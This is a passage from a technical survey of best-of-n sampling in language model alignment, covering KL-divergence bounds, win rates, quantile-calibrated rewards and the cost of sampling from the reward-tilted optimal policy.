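The estimate treats the winner as the best possible response and all lower-ranked responses as a continuum. With n = 100, a winner with a probability of one in a million under the base model gives 3.62 nats, the same as the formula. A probability of 1% gives 3.59 nats, and 10% gives 2.30. The developer then averages the estimates over many winners. Each estimate lies between zero and the formula's value, so for n = 100 the standard deviation is at most 1.8 nats, and averaging 400 estimates brings the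 standard error below 0.1.

When ε is the probability of the true best response, d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the KL. Developers usually don't know that probability, so the estimator uses the winning response's probability instead. Beirami and colleagues conjectured that the estimator's average is still an upper bound, and supported this with tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests, but didn't prove it.

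Their own decomposition of the gap leads to a short one. Let K(ρ) be the divergence from uniform of the rightmost point's position, given that the point lies between ρ and 1. Rescaling a segment from a to b shows that its response contributes π⁽ⁿ⁾(y)·K(a/b) to the true gap. The estimator subtracts (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ)·K(1−ε) from the formula whenever that response wins. Two facts then complete the proof:

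- K decreases as ρ increases. On a segment rescaled to unit length, the log density is (n−1)·log(1+ct) plus a constant, where c = (1−ρ)/ρ. The derivative of K with respect to c is the covariance of two increasing functions of t, which can't be negative.
- Since ε = b − a and b ≤ 1, the ratio a/b = 1 − ε/b is at most 1 − ε. Therefore K(a/b) is at least K(1−ε).

The factor 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ is at most 1, so the estimator never subtracts too much for any response. Its average is therefore at least the true KL, as conjectured. For the fair coin at n = 4, the estimator gives 0.50 nats, between the true KL of 0.46 and the formula's 0.64.

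Beirami and colleagues also tried the estimator on four prompts with an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model of 9 billion parameters. On prompts with little variety in the answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about 20 draws, while the estimator stayed close to a tighter upper bound. But the choice of prompts and rewards made large gaps more likely. They chose the prompts by hand, and the reward was either the response's log-probability under the base model or its brevity. The first reward makes the most probable response the best by definition, and the second favours short answers, which tend to be common. A learned reward model may give its highest score to a long answer that the base model would almost never repeat word for word, and then the correction is negligible.

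### A second proof and other divergences

Mroueh proved the upper bound in a different way, which also covers tied rewards and models with continuous outputs. The proof starts with E, an exponential random variable with mean 1, and has three steps:

1. Any reward distribution is the distribution of T(E) for some non-decreasing function T. Because T preserves order, the highest of n rewards has the same distribution as T applied to the largest of n independent exponentials. This is Alfréd Rényi's representation of order statistics, from 1953.
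2. The data processing inequality says that applying the same function to two random variables can't increase the KL divergence between them. The divergence between the winner's reward and an ordinary reward is therefore at most the divergence between the largest of n exponentials and a single one. Direct integration gives log n − (n−1)/n for the latter.
3. A second use of the inequality goes from rewards back to responses. It requires a rule, possibly random, that turns a reward into a response and reproduces both the base policy and best-of-n.

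Such a rule exists if every response has a different reward, as Beirami and colleagues assumed. It also exists when responses tie, if best-of-n breaks ties without regard to content, for example by returning the earliest draw. The formula is exact if no two responses have the same reward and the rewards have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. A model with finitely many responses cannot meet both conditions.

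The data processing inequality holds for many divergences, so the same proof bounds them too. For a divergence of the form E_{y∼π₀}[f(π⁽ⁿ⁾(y)/π₀(y))], where f is convex and f(1) = 0, the bound is the integral of f(n·u^(n−1)) over u from 0 to 1. The table gives Mroueh's results, with values for two choices of n. The Hellinger divergence uses f(x) = (1 − √x)² and ranges from 0 to 2.

| Divergence | Upper bound for best-of-n | n = 4 | n = 100 |
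|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π₀) | log n − (n−1)/n | 0.64 | 3.62 |
| KL(π₀‖π⁽ⁿ⁾) | n − 1 − log n | 1.61 | 94.4 |
| Chi-squared | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 1.29 | 49.3 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.47 | 0.945 |
| Hellinger | 2(√n − 1)²/(n+1) | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Rényi, order α | log( n^α/(α(n−1)+1) ) / (α−1) | 0.83 (α = 2) | 3.92 (α = 2) |

The total variation bound shows that a few nats can change a policy greatly. Only the top 4.5% of base responses by reward become more likely under best-of-100, and when rewards are continuous their share of the output rises from 4.5% to 99%. The two KL bounds differ so much because best-of-100 almost never returns a response from the lower half of the ranking, which greatly increases KL(π₀‖π⁽ⁿ⁾).

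Mroueh also substitutes the KL bound into the square-root bound for sub-Gaussian rewards, which shows that best-of-n gains at most √(2σ²·(log n − (n−1)/n)). For n = 100 and σ = 1, this limit is 2.69, while the classical bound √(2σ²·log n) is 3.03. The actual gain for normal rewards is 2.51.

### Win rate, and how many draws are worthwhile

The win rate against the base policy is the probability that a best-of-n response has a higher reward than a single base response, counting ties as half. The comparison involves n + 1 base responses: the n candidates and the opponent. If there are no ties, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1).

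Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound in general. The shortfall is at most (n−1)δ/2, and for large n it is at least about ε/2. In the refusal example, where ε = 10%, the win rate can't exceed 95%, because the opponent ties 10% of the time by giving the same refusal.

With continuous rewards, the win rate is 80% at n = 4, 94% at n = 16, 99% at n = 100 and 99.9% at n = 1,000. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 moves the policy another 2.3 nats from the base model and takes ten times the computation, but raises the win rate by only 0.9 percentage points. Beirami and colleagues conclude that "very good tradeoffs are achievable with n < 1000". This conclusion is sound for win rate, which can't rise above 100%, but the reward itself may still be growing. If rewards are normally distributed, the same increase in draws adds 0.73 standard deviations to the expected reward. The win rate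 is also measured with the same reward that selected the response, so a win rate of 99% doesn't mean that people would prefer the response 99% of the time.

They also conjecture that, for any model, the win rate of best-of-n at a given KL is at most that of the continuous case. In the continuous case, a win rate of τ requires a KL of log(τ/(1−τ)) + 1/τ − 2 nats.

An alternative to best-of-n is to keep sampling until a response reaches a reward threshold, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a base response passes with probability w, the divergence is log(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. A threshold that 2% of base responses pass gives a 99% win rate at 3.91 nats, with 50 draws on average. Best-of-99 reaches the same win rate and stays closer to the base policy, at 3.61 nats, but needs 99 draws.

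A developer can also select during generation, by drawing n candidates for each block of tokens and keeping the best before continuing. The KL is then at most the expected number of blocks times (log n − (n−1)/n). With eight blocks and four candidates per block, this bound is 5.1 nats, about the same as for best-of-440 on whole responses, although the model generates only as many tokens as it would for four full responses. Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise selection generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with an n ten times smaller. Blockwise selection needs a reward model that can score unfinished text, but the bound holds however poor those scores are.

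## When best-of-n matches the tilted optimum

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, while the tilted policy also depends on how far apart they are, so best-of-n can't be optimal for every reward. Yet in experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-n reached at least 98% of the highest gain on the estimated frontier, well ahead of methods that try to solve the KL problem directly.

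### A comparison at two nats

Suppose the base policy's rewards are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Best-of-19 then has a KL divergence of log 19 − 18/19 ≈ 2.0 nats and an average reward of 1.84. The tilted policy with the same divergence has λ = 0.5 and an average reward of 2.0, so best-of-19 achieves 92% of the largest gain possible at that divergence.

The lemma from Yang and colleagues on nearly optimal policies converts this shortfall into a distance between the two policies. When both have the same KL from the base policy, the lemma's inequality becomes an equality:

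KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π_λ) = (E_{π_λ}[r(y)] − E_{π⁽ⁿ⁾}[r(y)]) / λ ≈ 0.154/0.5 ≈ 0.31 nats

The policies differ mainly in how widely their rewards vary. The standard deviation of the rewards is 1 for the tilted policy and about 0.53 for best-of-19. About 16% of the tilted policy's responses have a reward above 3, and another 16% have a reward below 1. For best-of-19, these figures are 2.5% and 3.8%.

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n by a tilted policy, under what it calls strong assumptions. Its formula sets λ to σ divided by a standard approximation to the largest of n normal draws. For n = 19 and σ = 1, this gives λ ≈ 0.59 and an average reward of 1.68, below best-of-n's actual average of 1.84. A better λ could match the average but not the spread, because tilting a normal distribution doesn't change its variance.

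### Rewards that make the two policies identical

Best-of-n has a density ratio of n·u^(n−1), where u is the response's reward quantile, and the tilted policy has one of exp(r/λ)/Z. Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives

r = b + λ(n−1) · log u

where b is the highest possible reward. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that this is the only way to get exact equality when rewards are continuous and never tie. The probability that a base response has a reward of at most t must be exp((t − b)/c) for t ≤ b, with c = λ(n−1). In other words, the amount by which a response falls short of the ceiling b must have an exponential distribution with mean c. If a reward meets this condition, best-of-n lies on the frontier for every n, and the matching penalty strength is c/(n−1).

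The table compares best-of-19 with the optimum for this reward and three others, each with variance 1.

| Reward under the base policy | Gain of best-of-19 | Largest gain at the same KL | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling minus an exponential | 0.95 | 0.95 | 100% |
| Uniform | 1.56 | 1.56 | over 99.9% |
| Normal | 1.84 | 2.00 | 92% |
| Exponential | 2.55 | 3.50 | 73% |

Best-of-n does worst when the upper tail is long. It makes a response at most n times as likely as the base policy does, however high the reward. In the exponential case, the tilted policy makes a response with a reward of 10 about 530 times as likely.

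Best-of-n can also exactly match the tilted optimum when answers tie in reward. With right-or-wrong rewards and random tie-breaking, it multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by one factor and those of all wrong answers by another, which is a tilt for some λ. It is therefore optimal at every n, although it can reach only certain points on the frontier.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also measure how much a finite vocabulary disturbs the continuous result. They take d equally likely one-token responses and give the i-th a reward of b + c·log(i/d), the discrete version of the reward above. For n ≥ 4, the divergence between the two policies is

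KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π_λ) = n / (8(n−2)d²) + terms of order 1/d³

With n = 10 and 100 tokens, this is about 0.000016 nats. The result isolates the effect of discreteness, so it is not evidence that a large vocabulary would make the policies more similar when the reward has a different shape.

The exact condition may help explain an experimental result that Yang and colleagues found striking. They drew the base probabilities p at random and set the reward to log q, where q was a second random distribution. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. If they made q by the common method of drawing uniform numbers and dividing by their sum, then log q is the logarithm of a uniform number plus a constant, which is the reward shape that makes the two policies equal.

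### Long sequences of independent tokens

Yang and colleagues found another case where best-of-n nearly matches the tilted optimum. It covers many reward shapes but requires long responses. They assume that the base policy draws each of m tokens independently from a fixed distribution p, and that a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the tilted policy also draws its tokens independently, from a tilted version of p. A total KL budget of mδ nats gives each token δ nats.

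They then set n = exp(mδ) and ask what the winning response looks like. Its type is the fraction of the response made up by each token in the vocabulary. Under these assumptions, the type determines both the probability of a response and its reward. Sanov's theorem, a standard result about rare events, says that a base response has a type close to ν with a probability of roughly exp(−m · KL(ν‖p)). Among exp(mδ) draws, the expected number of responses of that type is therefore about

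exp( m · (δ − KL(ν‖p)) )

When m is large, types with KL(ν‖p) below δ appear many times among the draws, while those above δ almost never appear. Choosing the best draw then means maximising the average reward per token over all ν with KL(ν‖p) ≤ δ. This is the budgeted alignment problem for a single token, and its only solution is the tilt.

The proof bounds the probability that the winner has any other type. A vocabulary of K tokens allows at most (m+1)^K types, so it is enough for each wrong type to be exponentially unlikely:

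- Types with more reward than the tilt are too rare to appear among n draws. (The published bound for this case has an extra factor that doesn't hold, but the proof works without it.)
- Types with less reward lose to some other draw, except with a probability of about exp(−exp(m·a)) for some a > 0.
- Types with the same reward but different token frequencies are rarer than the tilted type by a factor of exp(−m · KL(ν‖p_λ)), where p_λ is the tilted token distribution. This follows from Csiszár's Pythagorean identity.

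The winner's token frequencies therefore converge to those of the tilted policy, and so does its reward per token. Because best-of-n has a KL of at most log n = mδ, the lemma on nearly optimal policies applies and gives

KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π_λ) / m → 0 as m → ∞

Yang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the earlier three-outcome example, using ten tokens and δ = 0.11, so that n ≈ 3. They describe the average frequencies under best-of-3 as remarkably close to the tilted ones. By direct calculation, best-of-3 gives about (0.30, 0.21, 0.49), only a little over halfway from the base policy's (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) to the tilt's (0.39, 0.16, 0.45). Most of the discrepancy arises because the tilt's budget is set to log n, or 1.1 nats, while best-of-3 diverges from the base policy by at most 0.43 nats. A tilt with a budget of 0.43 nats matches best-of-3 much better, giving about (0.31, 0.21, 0.48).

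The paper's abstract also says that the two policies must be close in KL divergence, but the theorem covers only the divergence per token. The total divergence grows without limit. The total reward of the best-of-n winner varies by a roughly constant amount, while the tilted policy's total reward varies by an amount proportional to √m. The tilted policy therefore gives the winner's narrow range of rewards a probability of order 1/√m, which makes the divergence at least about ½ log m. The divergence also grows when rewards are normally distributed. If the tilted policy has the same KL from the base policy as best-of-n, the divergence of best-of-n from it is 0.31 nats at n = 19, 0.49 at n = 100 and 0.81 at n = 10,000, but falls from 15% to 10% of that KL.

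### Exceptional responses

Matching averages leaves open how often each policy produces unusually good or bad responses. For the tilted policy, Yang and colleagues prove a large deviation principle, which gives the exponential rate at which such events become rarer as responses grow longer. The probability that the average reward per token is close to t is roughly exp(−m·J(t)), where

J(t) = KL(p_t‖p_λ)

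Here p_t is the tilted token distribution whose average reward is t.

In the three-outcome example at λ = 1, the tilted policy averages −1.060 per token. The rate is 0.21 nats per token for this average to fall to −1.492, the base policy's average, and 0.17 for it to rise to −0.693, the average at λ = 0.5.

Yang and colleagues conjecture that best-of-n obeys the same principle with the same function J, but their proof contradicts this for low rewards. For the selected response to score no better than an average base response, all n draws must score that badly, which happens with probability roughly 2⁻ⁿ. Since n = exp(mδ), this probability shrinks faster than any exponential in m, so no finite rate can describe it.

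The conjecture also fails for high rewards. The chance that at least one of n draws averages t or more is at most about n · exp(−m · KL(p_t‖p)), so the rate for best-of-n is at least KL(p_t‖p) − δ. For the rise to −0.693, this is 0.756 − 0.221 = 0.535 nats per token, about three times the tilted policy's rate. With 50 tokens, the tilted policy reaches that average about twice in 10,000 responses and best-of-n about twice in a trillion, ignoring factors that change slowly with length. Two policies with nearly the same average reward can therefore differ greatly in how often they produce responses with extreme rewards.

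### Sequences with memory

In real text, each token depends on the ones before it. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the theorem to Markov sequences, in which the next token depends only on a context of fixed length. They treat each context as a state, with probability P_ab of moving from state a to state b, and let the reward be a sum of terms r_ab, one for each move. With n = exp(mδ), the divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted policy again goes to zero. The proof is similar to the earlier one but uses a version of Sanov's theorem for the frequencies of moves between states.

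The tilted policy is more complicated here, because a token affects later rewards as well as its own. Its probability of moving from a to b at step t is

P_ab · exp(r_ab/λ) · h_t(b) / h_{t−1}(a)

where h_t(b) is the base policy's average of exp(future reward/λ) when it continues from b after step t. This factor lowers the probability of tokens that score well immediately but lead to poor continuations. Far from the end of the response, the probabilities settle to fixed values. The logarithm of Z per token tends to the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries P_ab · exp(r_ab/λ), and the derivative of that logarithm with respect to 1/λ is the reward per token.

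A language model with a limited context window is formally a Markov chain, but the theorem is of little practical use for one. With the GPT-2 vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, even two-token contexts give 2.5 billion states, and the frequencies of moves between states stabilize only in extremely long responses. The theorem also assumes that the chain can reach any state from any other, so the model can't have a token that ends the response.

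Both theorems also need a very large n. At the 0.42 nats per token that Ziegler and colleagues targeted, exp(mδ) is about 22,000 for their 24-token continuations and about 10¹⁸ for 100 tokens. A developer would normally keep n fixed as responses get longer, so the KL budget per token would shrink towards zero. If rewards are sums over independent tokens, the total reward becomes approximately normal as responses get longer, by the central limit theorem. Best-of-19 then stays about 0.31 nats from the tilt with the same KL, however long the response is.

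Many real rewards are not sums. One wrong step can ruin a proof, and a reward model usually scores a whole answer at once. The theorems therefore can't explain why best-of-n did so well in experiments with such models. More likely explanations are the shape of the reward distribution at the top of the range and the shared finite samples that made the measured agreement at high KL partly automatic.

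### A bound for finite n

Mroueh gives a bound that doesn't need long responses. If all rewards lie between −M and M, n = exp(Δ), and π_λ is the tilted policy with a KL of Δ, then

KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π_λ) ≤ √(2π) · (M/λ) · (exp(2M/λ) − 1) · exp(−Δ/2)

The last factor shrinks as n grows, but this doesn't show that the two policies converge. A larger budget also requires a smaller λ, which makes the factor exp(2M/λ) grow faster than exp(−Δ/2) shrinks. The tilted policy's density ratio is at most exp(2M/λ), so Δ can't exceed 2M/λ. The product of the last two factors is therefore at least exp(M/λ) − exp(−M/λ), which increases as λ falls.

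The lemma on nearly optimal policies gives a much simpler bound. Expected rewards can't differ by more than 2M, so KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π_λ) ≤ 2M/λ. Mroueh's bound is tighter only if 2M/λ is below about 0.6, which corresponds to n below 1.05, so it doesn't help for any n of 2 or more. For rewards spread evenly between −1 and 1 and n = 19, the actual divergence is 0.64 nats, the simple bound is 52, and Mroueh's bound is about 4 × 10²³.

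Better constants would not solve the problem. The proof treats the n draws as a reweighted sample from the tilted policy, whose error is of order √(χ²/n), where χ² is the tilted policy's chi-squared divergence from the base. The logarithm of 1 + χ² is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is at least as large as the KL. When the KL equals Δ = log n, χ² is therefore at least n − 1, so the error doesn't shrink as n grows. Drawing many more than exp(Δ) responses would reduce the error, but best-of-n could then exceed the budget Δ.

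### Why best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate

A response with quantile u beats a random base response with probability u when there are no ties. The win rate of any policy against the base policy is therefore its average u. Maximising win rate within a KL budget is the same alignment problem as before, with u as the reward, so the optimum is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(u(y)/λ) / Z

The objective now depends only on the order of the rewards, as best-of-n does. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n is essentially the solution of the KL-regularised problem for a monotone transformation of the reward, and describes it as Pareto-optimal for win rate against KL. For continuous rewards, best-of-n falls very slightly short of the optimum because it tilts by log u rather than u.

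| n | KL (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Best win rate at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 90.91% | 90.95% |
| 19 | 2.00 | 95.00% | 95.01% |

The difference is small because, once n is moderately large, most winners have quantiles u near 1, where log u is close to u − 1. Tilting by either function then gives almost the same policy. For large n, the shortfall in win rate is approximately 1/(2n³).

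Discrete models can behave similarly. Beirami and colleagues plot win rate against KL for a model whose three responses have average win rates of 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95 against the base policy, which implies base probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Best-of-n is close to the optimum, and both have higher win rates than sampling until a response passes a threshold at the same KL. At n = 4, best-of-n wins 76.0% of the time, and the best possible win rate at that KL is 76.1%.

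Maximizing average reward and maximizing win rate can favour different policies. In the normal example at 2 nats, best-of-19 wins 95% of comparisons with the base policy, while the policy tilted by the raw reward wins only 92%, even though its average reward is higher. That higher average comes from a few exceptional responses, but how much they win by doesn't affect the win rate.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* argues that win rate is often the more meaningful objective, because developers train reward models on comparisons and never observe a numerical reward. This is a good reason to distrust the scale of a learned reward, but the scale still has meaning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point difference in reward means that people prefer the better response 73% of the time, while a difference in quantile has no such fixed meaning. If the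 base policy's responses are nearly all equally good, moving from the median to the 99th percentile greatly raises the measured win rate but may barely improve the responses users receive.

### Training on quantiles

A developer can also train a policy to maximise win rate directly. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces the raw reward with a calibrated reward, the probability that a response beats a response from the base model to the same prompt, counting ties as half. For continuous rewards, this is the quantile u.

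When rewards are continuous, calibration also makes each λ produce the same KL and the same win rate on every prompt, because the quantiles are always uniform between 0 and 1. Raw rewards may vary widely on one prompt and hardly at all on another, so a single λ can produce very different divergences. When Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts from a dataset of helpful dialogues, the relation between raw score and rank differed considerably from prompt to prompt.

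The estimate of u comes from drawing K responses per prompt from the base policy and counting how many the new response beats. With probability at least 1 − η, its error is at most √(log(2/η)/(2K)) for every possible response. For K = 100, the value used in the paper, this bound is 0.14 at 95% confidence. A hundred responses can't distinguish the 99.5th percentile from the 99.9th, so the estimate is of little use once a policy wins nearly every comparison.

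Balashankar and colleagues trained a PaLM 2 model with PPO on these estimated quantiles and used a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. At a given KL, their policies had higher win rates on helpfulness and harmlessness than several competing methods, including two that trained a model to imitate best-of-n. Win rates on summaries were similar. PPO with calibrated rewards performed about as well as GRPO, which normalises rewards within each prompt during training, and came closer to best-of-n than PPO with raw rewards did. Part of the gap between training and best-of-n may therefore come from rewards whose scale varies between prompts. The judge agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, so small differences in win rate are weak evidence of what people would prefer.

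The best transformation of u changes if the developer also plans to apply best-of-n to the aligned model. The user then sees only the best of several responses, so training should concentrate on high quantiles. For best-of-4, Balashankar and colleagues found that a reward of exp(10u) was nearly optimal in calculations on a simple continuous model. In their experiments, it raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries, compared with the best competing method. They also considered an attacker who samples repeatedly until the model produces something harmful, which makes the worst response matter most. A reward of −exp(−10u), which penalises low quantiles heavily, improved the worst-of-n win rate by up to 5%.

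## Sampling from the tilted policy with limited computation

The formula for the tilted policy gives the probability of each response up to the constant Z, but not a practical way to sample responses. A language model writes one token at a time, so direct sampling would require the tilted policy's next-token probabilities, which depend on the rewards of every possible continuation.

### Tilting one token at a time

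Let V(y₁, …, y_t) be the average of exp(r(y)/λ) over the responses that the base policy produces when it continues from the first t tokens. Adding up the tilted probabilities of all responses that begin with those tokens gives

π_λ(y₁, …, y_t) = π₀(y₁, …, y_t) · V(y₁, …, y_t) / Z

Dividing this by the same expression for the first t − 1 tokens gives the token-level rule:

π_λ(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}) = π₀(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}) · V(y₁, …, y_t) / V(y₁, …, y_{t−1})

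V equals Z for an empty text and exp(r(y)/λ) for a finished response y. For a partial response, it is an average over all continuations, whose number grows exponentially with the remaining length. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* gives this as the reason that drawing even one token exactly is impractical.

Using the expected reward of the continuations in place of V can give the wrong token probabilities. Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability under the base model. A always leads to a reward of 1, while B has a 10% chance of leading to a reward of 3 and otherwise leads to 0. The expected reward is 1 after A and only 0.3 after B. At λ = 2, the tilted policy samples A with probability 55%. At λ = 0.5, it samples B with probability 85%, because it also tilts the later tokens, so 98% of its responses that start with B get the reward of 3.

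V at one prefix is the average of V over the next token, which Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, identify as a Bellman equation, the standard recursion for value functions in reinforcement learning. If the next token depends only on a short context, we can solve it backwards. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* does this to compute h_t, the look-ahead factor in its rule for Markov sequences. With G as the matrix of entries P_ab · exp(r_ab/λ), the recursion starts from a vector of ones after the last move and multiplies by G once for each earlier move:

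h_m = (1, …, 1), h_t = G · h_{t+1}

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the base policy moves to either with probability ½. Staying in A earns 1, staying in B earns 2, and switching earns nothing. At λ = 1, the tilted policy switches from A to B with probability 27% if one move remains, 45% if two remain and 57% if three remain. The probability approaches 64% as the number of remaining moves grows, because switching gives up a point now but makes the larger reward available later.

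Each backward step needs one multiplication for every possible move. There are four moves here, but about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for two-token contexts with the GPT-2 vocabulary, and each extra token of context multiplies that number by 50,257.

### Selecting among whole responses

Rejection sampling needs only an upper bound b on the reward, not V or Z. The developer draws a response y from the base policy, accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − b)/λ), and otherwise discards it and draws again. The probability of drawing and accepting y is π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) · exp(−b/λ), which is proportional to π_λ(y), so accepted responses follow the tilted policy exactly. The average number of draws is exp(b/λ)/Z. If b is the base policy's highest possible reward, this equals the largest value of π_λ(y)/π₀(y). For example, if the base model is correct 1% of the time, sampling from the tilted policy that is correct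 half the time takes 50 draws on average.

The difficulty is choosing b. Setting it too high by d multiplies the number of draws by exp(d/λ), so at λ = 0.1 an error of 0.5 means 148 times as many draws. If b is too low, the sampler treats all rewards above it as equal.

Soft best-of-n needs no bound and always stops after n draws. It returns candidate i with probability exp(r_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/λ). The table applies both methods to the same four candidates, with b = 3 for rejection sampling.

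| Reward | Chance of acceptance, λ = 0.5 | Soft best-of-4, λ = 0.5 | Soft best-of-4, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 1% | 13% |
| 1.0 | 1.8% | 5% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 5.0% | 13% | 26% |
| 2.4 | 30.1% | 81% | 41% |

Rejection sampling discards all four candidates 65% of the time and has to draw more. Soft best-of-4 must return one of the four, even if the tilted policy would rarely produce any of them, so it only approximates the tilt. As λ approaches zero, soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as λ grows, it approaches the base policy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) connects soft best-of-n to the Gumbel-max trick. Adding independent Gumbel noise, scaled by λ, to each candidate's reward and returning the candidate with the highest total gives the same probabilities.

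### Why the cost grows exponentially with KL

A typical response from the tilted policy has a log density ratio near KL(π_λ‖π₀), because the KL is the average log ratio over that policy's responses. The base policy produces such responses about exp(KL) times less often, so a developer has to draw roughly exp(KL) candidates from it for each draw the tilted policy would need.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) bounds the number of samples needed for importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution by reweighting samples from another. Let s be how far the log density ratio typically deviates from its mean under the tilted policy. The paper proves that exp(KL + O(s)) samples are enough for an accurate estimate and that exp(KL − O(s)) are too few for some quantities, including Z.

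The lower limit follows from Markov's inequality. Density ratios average 1 under the base policy, so a draw has a ratio above K with probability at most 1/K. Among n = exp(KL − t) draws, the chance that any log density ratio exceeds KL − t/2 is then at most exp(−t/2). At 10 nats, for example, there is at least an 86% chance that none of 403 draws has a log density ratio above 8. If rewards are normally distributed, the tilted policy gives only a third of its probability to responses at or below that level, but soft best-of-403 would usually have to choose from those responses alone.

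For normal rewards with variance 1, the log density ratio has a standard deviation of √(2 · KL) under the tilted policy. The last column allows for a log density ratio one standard deviation above its mean.

| KL (nats) | exp(KL) | Average reward of the tilted policy | Average best reward in exp(KL) draws | exp(KL + one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 55 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3,500 |
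| 10 | 22,000 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.9 million |

Even the best of exp(KL) draws usually falls short of the tilted policy's average, so exp(KL) is closer to a minimum sample size than a recommended one. For long responses made of many similar, nearly independent parts, the KL grows in proportion to length, while the fluctuations grow only as the square root of length. The exponent in the required number of draws is then close to the KL, which is itself large for such responses.

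A common alternative is to choose n from the variance of the weights, but this can give a much larger n than necessary. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this with binomial distributions. For 20 independent fair coins, each tilted to land heads 90% of the time, the KL is 7.4 nats and exp(KL) is about 1,600, while the variance rule gives about 20,000. They also warn that the variance estimated from the same sample is an unreliable test of convergence, because the estimate can be low when the sample has missed the rare responses with the largest weights.

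*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) recommends monitoring an effective sample size, which equals the exponential of the entropy of the normalised weights. For the four candidates above, it is 1.9 at λ = 0.5 and 3.7 at λ = 2. It is computed from the same sample, so it can also miss responses that have not appeared. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition that settles the range of sample sizes around exp(KL) that Chatterjee and Diaconis leave undecided.

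KL can also be a poor guide to the number of draws needed when density ratios vary widely. The model that goes from 1% to 50% correct has a KL of 1.61 nats, so exp(KL) is only 5, yet half of the tilted policy's responses are correct answers, which the base policy gives once in 100 draws. *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (Block and Shetty, 2026) instead bounds the number of draws using a threshold M on the density ratio. If the tilted policy gives responses with ratios of M or more a total probability of at most about ε, roughly M · log(1/ε) draws are enough to produce a response whose distribution is within ε of the tilted policy in total variation. The method doesn't need Z. For normal rewards with a KL of 2 nats and ε = 5%, M is about 200 and the number of draws is about 600, ignoring constant factors.

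Estimating Z is harder than producing a sample. Block and Shetty show that estimating Z to within a relative error of ε can take on the order of 1/ε² draws, even when no density ratio exceeds 4, while the number needed for sampling grows only as log(1/ε). For ε = 1%, that is 10,000 draws for estimation and 4.6 for sampling, again up to constants. A developer who wants one response from the tilted policy should therefore not start by estimating Z accurately.

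### How quickly soft best-of-n approaches the tilt

Write π_{n,λ} for the policy that soft best-of-n produces, averaged over the random candidates. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

KL(π_λ‖π_{n,λ}) ≤ log(1 + χ²/n)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the tilted policy from the base policy. To prove it, fix one candidate as y and average over the other n − 1. This gives

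π_{n,λ}(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) · E[ n / (exp(r(y)/λ) + Σ_i exp(r(Y_i)/λ)) ]

where the Y_i are the other candidates. The average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, so the expectation is at least n/(exp(r(y)/λ) + (n − 1)Z). The log ratio of π_λ(y) to π_{n,λ}(y) is therefore at most log(1 + (ρ(y) − 1)/n), where ρ(y) is the density ratio π_λ(y)/π₀(y). Averaging over the tilted policy and moving the average inside the logarithm gives the theorem, because ρ averages 1 + χ² under π_λ.

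For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With 100 draws, the divergence is therefore at most 0.1 nats whenever λ is at least 0.27. This limit grows quickly as λ falls, because sinh²(1/(2λ)) is 1.4 at λ = 0.5 and about 5,500 at λ = 0.1. For normally distributed rewards, χ² is exp(2 · KL) − 1. Reducing the bound to 0.05 nats then requires about 1,000 draws when the tilted policy is 2 nats from the base policy, and more than 400,000 when it is 5 nats away.

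The paper also states that the 1/n rate is the best possible in general, and offers a reward of 0 or 1 as an example. Direct calculation contradicts this. For the fair coin from earlier, at λ = 0.455, the divergence KL(π_λ‖π_{n,λ}) is 0.116 nats for n = 2, 0.021 for n = 4, 0.0029 for n = 8 and 0.0006 for n = 16. The bounds are 0.278, 0.148, 0.077 and 0.039. When there are finitely many responses and n is large,

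π_{n,λ}(y) / π_λ(y) ≈ 1 + (1 + χ² − ρ(y))/n

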